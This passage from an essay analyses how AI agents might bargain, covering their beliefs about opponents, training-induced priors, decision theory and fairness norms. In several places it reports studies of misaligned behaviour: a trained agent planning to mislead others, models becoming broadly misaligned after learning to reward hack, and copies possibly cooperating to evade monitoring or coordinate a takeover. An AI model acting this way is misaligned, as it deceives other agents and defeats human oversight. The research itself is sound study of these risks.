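Kim interprets this pattern as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to treat AIs as more rational than people. Either way, the expectation would be of limited use in bargaining. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows it, the guessing game has one answer, but the Hard/Flexible game still has several equilibria.

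Working out how a particular opponent reasons is harder. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, against opponents that reasoned up to nine steps deep. In one game, a variant of the Nash demand game, each player demanded from 1 to 20. If the demands added up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand received 80% of that demand and the other received nothing, so the best reply to a high demand was to ask for slightly less.

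When the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning, the four models made exactly the right demand in 49% to 88% of trials. When they had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves, they did so in 0.5% to 2.5% of trials, and few of their wrong demands were close to the right one. In a different game, where players gain a bonus by slightly undercutting each other's requests, the models chose correctly in at least 80% of trials when working from past moves. Success in one game is weak evidence that a model can infer how an opponent reasons in another. All four models did better in trials where they explicitly considered what the opponent expected of them, although Sonnet did this in only 6% of trials.

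A model may also improve with experience without understanding its opponents any better. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5 decide whether to join a project at an announced price. Each participant gained more if others joined too. In equilibrium, the number who join depends on the current price, not on past rounds. When others' choices mattered a lot and the price rose steadily, seeing three rounds of history roughly halved the typical gap between the number who joined and the equilibrium number, from 11.1 agents to 5.6. With one irregular sequence of prices, the gap was 13.9 even with six rounds of history, about the same as in a baseline without history.

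Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly extending trends rather than reasoning about each other. Their results are more mixed, because three rounds of history reduced the gap to 8.8 with another irregular sequence.

Sometimes an agent's own behavior produces the evidence that sustains its wrong belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas that a small DeepSeek model played against fixed opponents. The model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before deciding on a move, and it rarely recovered when that belief was wrong.

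One opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the model's previous move. The model misidentified this opponent in almost half of their rounds. In 94.6% of those cases, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then switched to a wrong answer. As defections accumulated on both sides, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, although tit-for-tat was only returning the model's own defections. The model had access to only the last ten rounds, which can make the two strategies impossible to tell apart.

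Bargaining could produce a similar loop. If an agent expects others to play Hard and always plays Flexible, its regular partners learn that they get more by playing Hard against it. They start to do so, and the agent's expectation comes true.

Other models have also failed to adjust over several rounds. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a game in which four players contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions typically decline over the rounds, but the models' stayed level or rose. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so this may not hold for today's leading systems. Longer reasoning is not a reliable remedy, since Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* and found that it did not consistently lead to better decisions.

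A model can also hold a fairly accurate belief and fail to act on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read three open-weight models' beliefs from their internal activity. These internal beliefs were usually more accurate than the beliefs the models stated when asked. But in repeated games, the models' belief updates drifted away from Bayes' rule and became too small. In about 95% of games, the best reply to a model's internal belief would have earned more than the moves it made.

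Zhang and Sarkar, by contrast, found that models' moves closely matched their stated beliefs when the prompt described the opponent. The results may differ because their models could reason in writing first, while Sobotka and colleagues asked for only the letter of the chosen action in the repeated games. Still, the convergence proofs assume both Bayesian updating and best replies, and it isn't safe to assume that current models do either.

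### Expectations that come from training

A model's prior about people can come from its training data. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on matched sets of synthetic documents about how people use AI. The documents described the same tasks, but users in the "prosocial" set mostly wanted to help others, while users in the "antisocial" set mostly wanted to exploit them. The models trained on these two sets treated people differently.

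In a trust game, each model could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the player had returned little, the antisocial model sent an average of $0.08 and the prosocial model $4.30. The antisocial model sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so distrust of people seems to explain its choice better than a general reluctance to take risks.

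The training also changed how the model interpreted evidence. Kumar and colleagues showed each model requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, preceded by five others from the same user. The other models were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to attribute bad intent after a history that suggested exploitation than after one that suggested helpfulness. The history made no difference to the antisocial model, which already saw bad intent in 99% of these ambiguous requests when shown no history.

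When antisocial documents made up only 1% of its training text, a model endorsed their view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. A developer could therefore accidentally give a model a suspicious prior.

However, changes in play do not always come from changes in expectations. In a simulated fishery, one antisocial agent among four ordinary ones caused all 15 groups to exhaust the fish within a year. The antisocial agent planned to mislead the others in every run, so the training may have changed its aims as well as its beliefs about other agents. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the trust game with another model, OLMo, the antisocial version sent a stranger $1.10 and the prosocial version sent $3.40, even though the antisocial version expected slightly more back.

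Deliberate attempts to instill a belief may also have less effect than they appear to. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in ultimatum games. The models almost always chose a matching strategy, but the greedy and selfless ones fell short of the expected outcomes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to teach models that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores them, is acceptable, hoping that this would keep the models from becoming more broadly misaligned when they later learned to reward hack. The models spoke favorably of reward hacking but became broadly misaligned anyway. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override existing ones. A model taught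 that other AIs bargain fairly might likewise say so in tests but still act on an older expectation under pressure.

### How likely expectations are to become fixed

Training reward shapes a model's expectations only coarsely. In the Hard/Flexible game, every estimate below 0.4 leads to the same move and earns the same reward, so reward alone cannot favor 0.35 over 0.1. Reward also does little to distinguish a prior that is slow to change with evidence from one that changes easily but has the same average, unless training includes opponents that behave in surprising ways. Such details may depend on what the model has read or on accidents of training.

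Ordinary evidence should correct many mistaken expectations in systems that bargain often, for small stakes, with partners whose behavior is fairly stable. It will help much less with a first bargain over something large. It will also help less if a system commits without looking at the evidence, or if its own behavior keeps producing evidence for what it already believes.

An agent that reflects on a poor prior usually has reason to improve it. One exception is an agent whose opponents know that it will go on expecting concessions whatever it sees. They can predict that it will keep playing Hard, so their best reply is to concede. The stubborn prior then works like a commitment, and the agent may prefer to keep it. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might also keep acting on an old prior, even after learning that it is inaccurate.

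Expectations can also be checked independently, against what other agents went on to do. But accurate forecasts in familiar bargains don't show which prior is right for an unprecedented one. Alice and Bob each forecast their own population correctly, so both would have passed such a test before they met.

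## Choice of decision theory

How an agent should bargain with a copy of itself depends on the choice of decision theory, even if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. The copy will probably make the same choice as the agent, but the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and decision theories disagree about whether the agent should take this correlation into account. This could matter in practice because thousands of copies of one model can work for different clients at once, including clients on opposite sides of a deal.

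### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The Kimi experiment, which made a language model more sympathetic to causal decision theory (CDT), used a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the model. Each copy chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the agent's points first and its copy's second.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
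| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that under CDT, an outcome counts for or against an act only insofar as it depends causally on the act. The agent can't influence its copy, and defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent defects. Its copy also defects, and both get nothing.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act with the highest expected payoff, conditional on its taking that act. Let a be the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2a − 1 on average and defecting is worth 2b, so an EDT agent cooperates when a exceeds b by more than one half. If the agent and its copy are certain to act alike, a is 1 and b is 0, so the agent cooperates.

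Copies of a language model may choose differently, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Two copies have the same chance of cooperating, but their choices are drawn separately. If a model knows that its chance is 60%, its own choice tells it nothing new about its copy. The copy's chance of cooperating is then 0.6 whether the model cooperates (a) or defects (b), so EDT favors defecting. If the model instead considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, a is 2/3 and b is 1/3, which is still too small a gap for EDT to favor cooperating. A model therefore has less evidential reason to cooperate with a copy when it knows its own chance of cooperating more precisely.

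Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids this dependence. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If the output is a probability x of cooperating, both copies use it and each earns x points on average, so the best output is to cooperate every time. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) also always cooperates, because that policy would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation.

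Following FDT does not make an agent kind. An FDT agent defects against an opponent that is sure to cooperate whatever it does, because defecting earns 2 points instead of 1 and the opponent's choice doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure.

*Can you control the past* uses an extreme version of the game to argue that CDT is wrong. Two software copies of an agent are in distant rooms with exactly the same inputs and no randomness, so they always act alike. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the other writes the same sentence. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. An agent that takes the thousand can be sure its copy has done the same, so both miss out on the million.

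A reader of the essay objected that these agents are deterministic. If the agent is going to defect, then "if it had cooperated" is an impossible supposition, and anything follows from an impossible supposition, including that the copy would still have defected. FDT needs a way to reason about what would follow if a procedure had a different output, and nobody has a complete account of how to do this. The gap is especially awkward for near-copies, such as two versions of a model with slightly different training.

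### Predictors and letters

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other theories without involving copies of the agent. Anthropic describes it in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report on tests of one model in two configurations. The agent can take only box B or both box A and box B. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1 million if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to take only box B, or nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

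The predictor has already acted, so a CDT agent takes both boxes, which brings $1,000 more regardless of what is in box B. EDT and FDT agents take only box B ("one-boxing"). For an EDT agent, one-boxing has the higher average payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

EDT and FDT recommend different actions in another problem. An agent may have a hidden scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying can't remove a scandal that already exists.

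Suppose scandals occur 1% of the time. An agent with a policy of refusing loses $1.5 million on average. An agent with a policy of paying suffers the same scandals and also pays $100 million in the other 99% of cases, so it loses $100.5 million on average. An EDT agent that expected such letters would want to bind itself to refuse before one arrived.

### The Hard/Flexible game against a copy

Suppose a CDT agent plays the Hard/Flexible game against its copy and thinks that strangers play Hard 20% of the time. If it treats its copy like any stranger, it expects a payoff of 56 from Hard and 46 from Flexible. It therefore plays Hard, its copy does the same, and both get nothing.

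A more careful CDT agent might use its own leanings to predict its copy. If it leans toward Hard, it expects the copy to do the same, which makes Flexible the better choice, but once it leans toward Flexible, Hard becomes better again. Its deliberation can settle only on the mixed equilibrium of the original game, in which each copy plays Hard 40% of the time and gets an average payoff of 42.

An EDT agent has to judge how closely the copy's choice is tied to its own. Suppose the copy is bound to make the same choice with probability c, and otherwise plays Hard 20% of the time, as a stranger would. Hard is then worth 56 − 56c and Flexible is worth 46 + 4c, so the agent plays Flexible when c is above 1/6. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, c would have to be above 1/2. A looser connection is enough here because the agent gives up only 10 points by playing Flexible against a stranger, but would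 lose 50 by playing Hard against a copy that always matches it.

FDT agents play Flexible. If both copies play Hard with probability x, each averages 50(1 − x²), which is highest when x is zero.

So the choice of theory can determine whether the agents split evenly or fight, but only if they are closely enough related. Against an unrelated system, c is zero and all three theories give the same 40% threshold for p, although an updateless agent may still apply that threshold to its old prior.

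It isn't obvious which decision theory a developer should want. Anthropic's system card points out that models disposed to EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. But the same disposition might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models. The Kimi experimenters see some safety benefit in CDT, because copies of a scheming model would have more trouble coordinating a takeover, but also a risk of turf wars between CDT agents inside a company.

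### How training moved one model toward CDT

The Kimi experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In some, two market stalls set prices or two boats fished a lake. Others had almost no story. In one of these, the model had to name a color, and the score depended only on whether it and its copy chose warm or cool colors. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner," "defect" and "decision theory," but Kimi K2.6 reliably recognized the game.

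At each of 70 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The experimenters scored each answer by how many points it would earn, on average, against the other 15. Training then strengthened the reasoning behind answers that scored above their group's average and weakened the reasoning behind those that scored below it.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores 24/15, or 1.6. The group average is 0.75, so training weakens cooperation and strengthens defection. The same thing happens at every mix:

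| Cooperators out of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

A defector always scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator in the same group, while the group's average score equals the share of answers that cooperate. Training therefore moves the model toward always defecting, which gives an average score of zero, even though the answers it strengthens at each step scored higher than the ones it weakens.

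The scoring rule compares cooperating with defecting while holding the other 15 answers fixed, much as a CDT agent holds its copy's choice fixed. A rule that matched each answer against an identical one would have favored cooperating instead, because cooperators would have scored 1 and defectors 0.

The model's reasoning changed along with its choices. In the market-stall game at the first step, Kimi noticed that it would earn more by cutting its price, whatever the other stall did. After going back and forth for a long time, it decided that two identical models would make the same choice, so it should hold its price. By the last step, it still noticed that the other stall was a copy, but concluded from this that both would defect.

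The change carried over to questions with no game in them. The experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. On 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers moved from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Of those 24, only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties. The model therefore hadn't just memorized what to do in one game.

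But the model's new view depended on the wording of the question. After training, it usually called cooperation with a twin irrational. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where many users favor one-boxing, recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it answered no in all 20 attempts, both before and after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have led the model back to the arguments for cooperating.

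### How much this says about ordinary training

The experimenters acknowledge that developers are very unlikely to train their models on games that copy the twin prisoner's dilemma. More varied training with several agents would reward CDT-style reasoning less directly, so the pressure toward CDT could be much weaker and noisier. However, developers could also do far more of this training than the experiment's 70 steps on 32 prompts.

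In half the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. With those payoffs, copies that can randomize independently would do best by cooperating about 56% of the time, which earns each about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1 if they always cooperate. So in those prompts a model that defected some of the time was not necessarily reasoning badly, even by FDT's standards, although training pushed the model's defection well beyond the optimal rate.

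There are theoretical reasons to expect a similar pressure elsewhere. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, modeled a reinforcement learner as an agent that acts and is then scored by an overseer, and studied how such agents behave in problems like Newcomb's. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) about algorithms that learn how much reward to expect from each act. Under some assumptions, these algorithms can settle only on a policy that still looks best to an agent that knows it will follow that policy. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take both boxes, because an agent that knows it will take only one box also knows it would get an extra $1,000 by taking box A too.

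The same essay describes how exploration can have this effect. Suppose an agent usually cooperates with an opponent that tries to predict and imitate it. Now and then the agent defects at random to see what happens. The opponent can't foresee these defections, so the agent gains from them and learns to defect more. The opponent learns to expect this, and cooperation breaks down.

Developers may be able to prevent the shift. The Kimi experimenters suggest training or instructing a model to pick and follow the policy it would selfishly want all its instances to follow. In the original game, every answer would then be to cooperate, so training would have no defections to strengthen. They also describe how this defense could fail. If defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points, the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time, and a model that can't randomize reliably will drift toward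 always defecting. An external source of random numbers might solve that problem.

Another option is to tell the model to use CDT during training, so that training ties the behavior to the instruction rather than to the model's own views. This could backfire if the instruction makes the model use CDT reasoning more often than it otherwise would, training rewards that reasoning, and the habit persists after the instruction is removed.

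### What current models favor

The 130 attitude questions in the Kimi experiment come from DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, DTBench also has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers, including questions about what a given theory recommends in a particular situation. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked every answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions, and the benchmark's creators think a perfect or near-perfect score is possible.

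The attitude questions ask what an agent should do, or which argument is better, when decision theories disagree. They have no objectively correct answers. EDT and FDT agree on most of them, so a high "EDT" score mainly shows that a model rejects CDT.

In 2026, researchers working with DTBench found that the better an Anthropic model does on the capability questions, the more consistently it rejects CDT. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's models, so capability statistically accounts for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models and about 30% among OpenAI's. The relationship is unusually strong at Anthropic but also holds elsewhere. The correlation was 0.80 across all developers and 0.78 without Anthropic's models.

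Anthropic has reported the same link in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the later card, models also agree with EDT more often when they reason for longer.

It also reports signs that "EDT" is the wrong label. When allowed to reason longest, Mythos 5 brought up FDT in most of its answers. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same act, and it always chose that act. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose the act FDT recommended in 10. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so these counts rely on the model's own reading of the theory.

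Cooper reviewed 17 answers in which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with evidential decision theory (EDT), excluding questions that also test something else. In 13 of these, EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) agreed, so a preference for FDT can't explain why the model departed from EDT. In one of those 13, the model made a choice like quitting smoking because smoking is a sign of a gene that causes cancer, even though quitting wouldn't remove the gene. Cooper reads both EDT and FDT as recommending the equivalent of smoking in that case.

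The questions Cooper set aside show how hard attitudes are to measure. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her learning program will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could favor EDT and still think no warning is necessary.

### Why more capable models reject CDT

Perhaps the arguments against CDT are good, and better reasoners are more likely to accept them. The link with longer reasoning supports this explanation, since thinking for longer doesn't change a model's training. But the study that reported the 0.97 correlation found the effect of reasoning effort on attitudes too noisy to say much about, at least in the newest models.

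Another possibility is that all models lean equally toward EDT, and more capable ones are just better at working out which answer fits that leaning. DTBench tested this with groups of questions about the same scenario. Among models that understood a scenario equally well, those with greater overall capability were still more likely to favor EDT, so understanding of the particular problem doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern.

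The text that models train on may also matter. Much of the online writing about decision theory comes from communities that favor one-boxing, and a more capable model might absorb their conclusions more thoroughly. One transcript in Anthropic's system card offers some support for this. Asked about the letter and the scandal, Mythos 5 recognized the problem from a 2017 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recalled that they recommend refusing, and noted that the "expected answer" was no. It had also worked through each theory's reasoning, so it's hard to tell how much that reasoning contributed.

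In a small informal test in early 2026, seven leading models from different developers all one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. The tester then asked whether they would still do so if box B could hold only $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing would yield an average of about $991 and taking both boxes about $1,010. Two models changed their answers. Grok 4 calculated roughly these averages and still one-boxed, which seems more like repeating a familiar answer than choosing the option that pays more. However, one-boxing would still pay slightly more if the predictor were perfect, and the test used too few prompts to show how stable the answers were.

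A third explanation is that a model may defer, answering as it thinks its developer or some other authority would want. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to ignore philosophers' consensus. That is evidence of deference to philosophers, who lean toward taking both, rather than to Anthropic. It also suggests that Claude models might reject CDT even more often if they deferred less.

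The near-perfect correlation between capability and attitudes among Anthropic's flagship models doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because release date predicts those attitudes equally well (both correlations are 0.97). Each new model was more capable than the last and had newer training text and different training, so any of these could be responsible. Shared text seems to be at least part of the answer, because it would help explain why models from rival companies now name the same theory. When the Kimi experimenters asked for the correct decision theory 100 times, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT every time.

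Capability alone doesn't guarantee the trend, whatever produced it. After training on prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi favored CDT more often than before, even though it still answered almost 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly and could identify what each theory recommends.

### Whether reflection would lead to one theory

If better reasoning leads AIs away from CDT, their starting points might not matter much, because they could all end up at the same theory. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, argue that agents following theories like it do better. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get a million dollars while CDT agents get a thousand, and an agent that cares about results would notice this and switch theories.

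Soares gives an example that doesn't involve a predictor. Alice and Bob know that a market will offer one of two trades, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1, or Bob gains $1 million and Alice loses $1. They can't pay each other afterwards. If both accept whichever trade comes up, each gains almost $500,000 on average. But once the trade is known, the one who would lose a dollar has a reason to refuse. Soares argues that agents with a theory like functional decision theory (FDT) would accept anyway, and would profit more than others.

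Soares also thinks that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people constantly give away how they make decisions. For example, a job candidate's manner reveals whether the candidate will be bold, and the interviewer reacts to it. If Soares is right, AIs would have many chances to discover that CDT costs them money.

DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to one-boxing, disputes all of this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Resolving to be bold makes a candidate seem more confident, but this is an ordinary causal effect, so a CDT agent would make the same resolution. A shy candidate can't undo a bad first impression by suddenly acting boldly. According to what philosophers call the tickle defense, once people know their own inclinations and why they are making a choice, they often learn little more from the choice itself about how others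 have already reacted.

More generally, DiGiovanni argues that there is no neutral measure by which one theory wins. One-boxers measure success by how agents with each policy fare, and CDT loses on that measure. A CDT agent replies that the predictor offered one-boxers a better choice of boxes, and that anyone facing the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. If success means having the policy that looked best at the outset, UDT trivially does best, since that is the policy UDT agents pick.

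Agents that acquire more resources can outcompete the rest, whatever anyone thinks of their reasoning. But resources may not be a neutral measure of decision theories, because a CDT agent can get many of the same gains by making commitments. If it expects the market in Soares's example, it can bind itself in advance to accept either trade, as long as the other party does the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can use a conditionally cooperative program like those described earlier, because the programs read each other and the cooperation works through ordinary cause and effect.

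An agent that follows causal decision theory would miss out if it did not anticipate the market. But in that case, Alice's willingness to lose a dollar helps her only if Bob's willingness depends on hers. According to DiGiovanni, Soares would need a separate argument that Alice's and Bob's decision procedures are so closely linked.

On this account, competition rewards agents that others treat well after observing them. Such agents need not always act as they would have wanted to commit to act. Suppose a stranger flips a coin and says, "It came up tails, so I'm asking you for $100. If it had come up heads, I would have paid you $10,000, but only if I predicted that you would pay now." An updateless agent pays, because before the flip a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. If nothing like this ever happens again and nobody is watching, the agent just loses $100, and selection would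 work against it.

A reader of the essay replied that this concedes the main point, because if CDT agents have to bind themselves to act like FDT agents to keep up, CDT is being outcompeted. DiGiovanni answers that CDT agents need to act this way only where a commitment influences how others treat them. Many bargaining problems aren't like that. If two agents commit before either can see what the other has done, Alice's decision to ask for a fair share doesn't cause Bob to ask for one.

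Even if Alice and Bob share a theory such as FDT, their choices may not match, for the reasons given earlier. Each may even have a reason to make their decision independent of the other's. If Alice can do this, and is confident enough that Bob will concede, she gains by doing so and playing Hard. The proposal that everyone commit to fair demands and penalize unfair ones would work only if nearly all capable agents adopted it or adapted their demands to those who did. Two updateless agents face the same difficulty, since each avoids letting the other's demand influence its own, which leaves them in a game of Chicken again.

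DiGiovanni's case is strongest against the claim that competition will favor agents with certain decision theories. It leaves open whether AIs might converge on the same decision theory because they find the same arguments persuasive. Leading models already largely agree in what they say about decision theory, but they have learned from much the same writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that independent reasoners would converge.

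People who have studied the question for decades still disagree. In a 2009 survey of philosophers mentioned in *Can you control the past*, 31% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21% favored taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. About half of that last group said they weren't familiar enough with the problem, so the survey somewhat understates the share of informed philosophers who have a view. But those who have one are divided.

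### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

An AI that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, might change its decision theory on purpose. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem has a good reason to do this. If the predictor will examine its code tomorrow, rewriting itself today to one-box will cause box B to contain a million dollars. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after the agent that would result.

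The new agent wouldn't follow FDT across the board. Suppose the original agent rewrites itself at noon. At that moment, it is still a CDT agent, and it asks what the rewrite will cause:

- If a predictor examines the code at 12:01, the rewrite can influence the prediction. The agent therefore makes sure that its successor will one-box in this case, and the successor gets the million.
- If a predictor examined the code at 11:59, box B is already full or empty. The agent sees no benefit in a successor that leaves $1,000 behind, so it builds one that takes both boxes. The predictor, if it was good enough, foresaw all this and left box B empty.

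The agent will therefore treat predictions differently depending on whether they were made before or after noon, even if all the predictors are equally accurate. Further reflection doesn't remove the difference, because the agent still can't affect the predictions made before noon by changing its mind. It might well understand that agents who started out with FDT would have received the million.

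Copies raise the same issue. If someone copies the agent after noon, both agents have the code it wrote at noon. The original had a reason to make that code cooperative, because it could see that this would cause both to cooperate. But if someone copied the agent at 11 a.m., the two agents rewrite themselves separately. Each believes it can't influence the other's rewrite, so each has a reason to build a successor that will defect against the other's.

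This could seriously affect bargaining. Two companies might start from the same model and each develop it into a system that bargains for them. The two systems may still reason alike because of their shared origin, which predates any changes they made to themselves. If the original model followed CDT, its descendants could ignore that similarity however much they improved themselves. They would then play Hard in the Hard/Flexible game whenever p was below 0.4, even though an EDT agent with a p of 0.2 would need only a one-in-six chance of matching to play Flexible.

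AI systems that start with causal decision theory (CDT) could still avoid a fight if they can inspect each other's programs before either commits, because CDT then gives them a reason to offer conditional cooperation. The lasting influence of their original theory matters most when they have to commit without that inspection.

Nobody has worked out in detail what such a successor would be like. Some participants in online discussions doubt that its theory would divide neatly into one rule for things before noon and another for things after, since what the agent builds depends on which problems it expects. If it expected only predictors that had not yet examined its code, it might build a successor that follows FDT without exception, because the exceptions wouldn't seem worth the effort. That successor would one-box even if it unexpectedly met a predictor that had acted before noon. So one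 should expect a CDT agent that plans carefully to leave a trace of CDT in its successor, though a less careful agent might leave it out by accident.

### How likely a decision theory is to become fixed

Training reward can strongly influence a model's decision theory, as the Kimi experiment shows, but only in situations where the theories recommend different acts and one of those acts earns more reward. In most tasks the theories recommend the same act, so reward doesn't favor any of them. A model's views may then depend on what it has read or on training for something else. Developers who want a particular theory would have to aim for it and check the model's choices as well as its stated opinions, because a model can endorse FDT in discussion and still defect when it plays a game.

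Experience won't reliably correct an AI system's decision theory. A CDT agent that got nothing in a hundred twin prisoner's dilemmas would learn that its copies defect, which gives it no causal reason to cooperate next time. An EDT agent with the same record would notice that its copies had always done what it did, and would take this as a reason to cooperate. The two agents agree about what happened and would make the same forecast of how closely copies match, but they draw different conclusions about what to do.

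Agents also differ in how much they would want to change their decision theory. An FDT agent has little reason to adopt another. An EDT agent that foresees letters like the one about the scandal would bind itself to refuse, which would bring its future behavior closer to UDT. A CDT agent would revise how it deals with later predictors and copies, but by its own standard it has no reason to give weight to connections that predate the revision. It could come to do so if it changed its views about rationality itself, as some philosophers have, or if its developers retrained it.

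There is no agreed standard for judging whether a change in an AI's decision theory is an improvement. Comparing how much money agents make doesn't provide one, because the theories disagree about which agents to compare. An AI's decision theory is therefore more likely than its forecasts about other agents to stay, at least in part, where training put it. Its general opinions could still change a lot, as newer models' opinions already have, but it could keep treating agents with which it shares a past much as it did at the start.

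## Fairness norms

Two agents who disagree about which share is fair can end up with nothing, even if they forecast each other's behavior well, follow the same decision theory and want no more than a fair share.

### Three ways to divide 100 units

Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units of computing time to divide, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Alice values every unit equally, so x units are worth x to her. Each additional unit is worth less to Bob than the one before. He values x units at the square root of x, so 25 units are worth 5 to him and all 100 are worth 10.

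A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome as the fair or reasonable agreement. Three such rules give three different answers here:

- Equal division gives each party 50 units, whatever the units are worth to it.
- The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If Alice gets x units, the product is x√(100 − x), which is largest when x is 66.7. Bob gets only 33.3 because extra units add little to his gain, which would also make him averse to gambling with them.
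- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Alice could gain at most 100 and Bob at most 10, so x/100 has to equal √(100 − x)/10. Alice gets 61.8 units and Bob gets 38.2, which gives each of them 61.8% of their maximum.

If Alice insists on the Nash solution and Bob on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she claims 66.7 of the 100 available units and he claims 38.2. Their claims total 104.9, so bargaining fails, although each is asking only for the share an impartial rule would give them. Alice has turned down the 61.8 units she would get under Bob's solution, and Bob has turned down the 33.3 he would get under hers, because they disagree over 4.9 units.

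If they swapped rules, their claims would total only 95.1, leaving 4.9 units to share. So a disagreement about fairness leads to conflict only when each party favors a rule that is better for itself. But developers have a reason to choose such rules for systems that will represent them.

### When trained agents disagree about fairness

Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement and illustrate it with a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays the first player 4 and the second player 1. The other pays each of them 2. Different principles favor the first option, the second option, and a coin toss between them. The first option has the higher total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and the coin toss has the largest product of average gains (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone).

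They also trained agents with different norms to play together in a grid world. Two coins appear at a time. Both agents have to step on the Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching color can take the Disagreement coin. Always collecting the Cooperation coin produces the highest total reward but benefits one agent more than the other. Under a norm that also takes inequality into account, the worse-off agent may take a Disagreement coin now and then. Each agent punishes behavior that it classifies as a violation.

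Scores ranged from 0, when cooperation failed, to 1, the best possible result under one of the two norms. Two agents that maximized the total scored 0.82, and two that took inequality into account scored 0.95. Pairs with different norms scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which norm.

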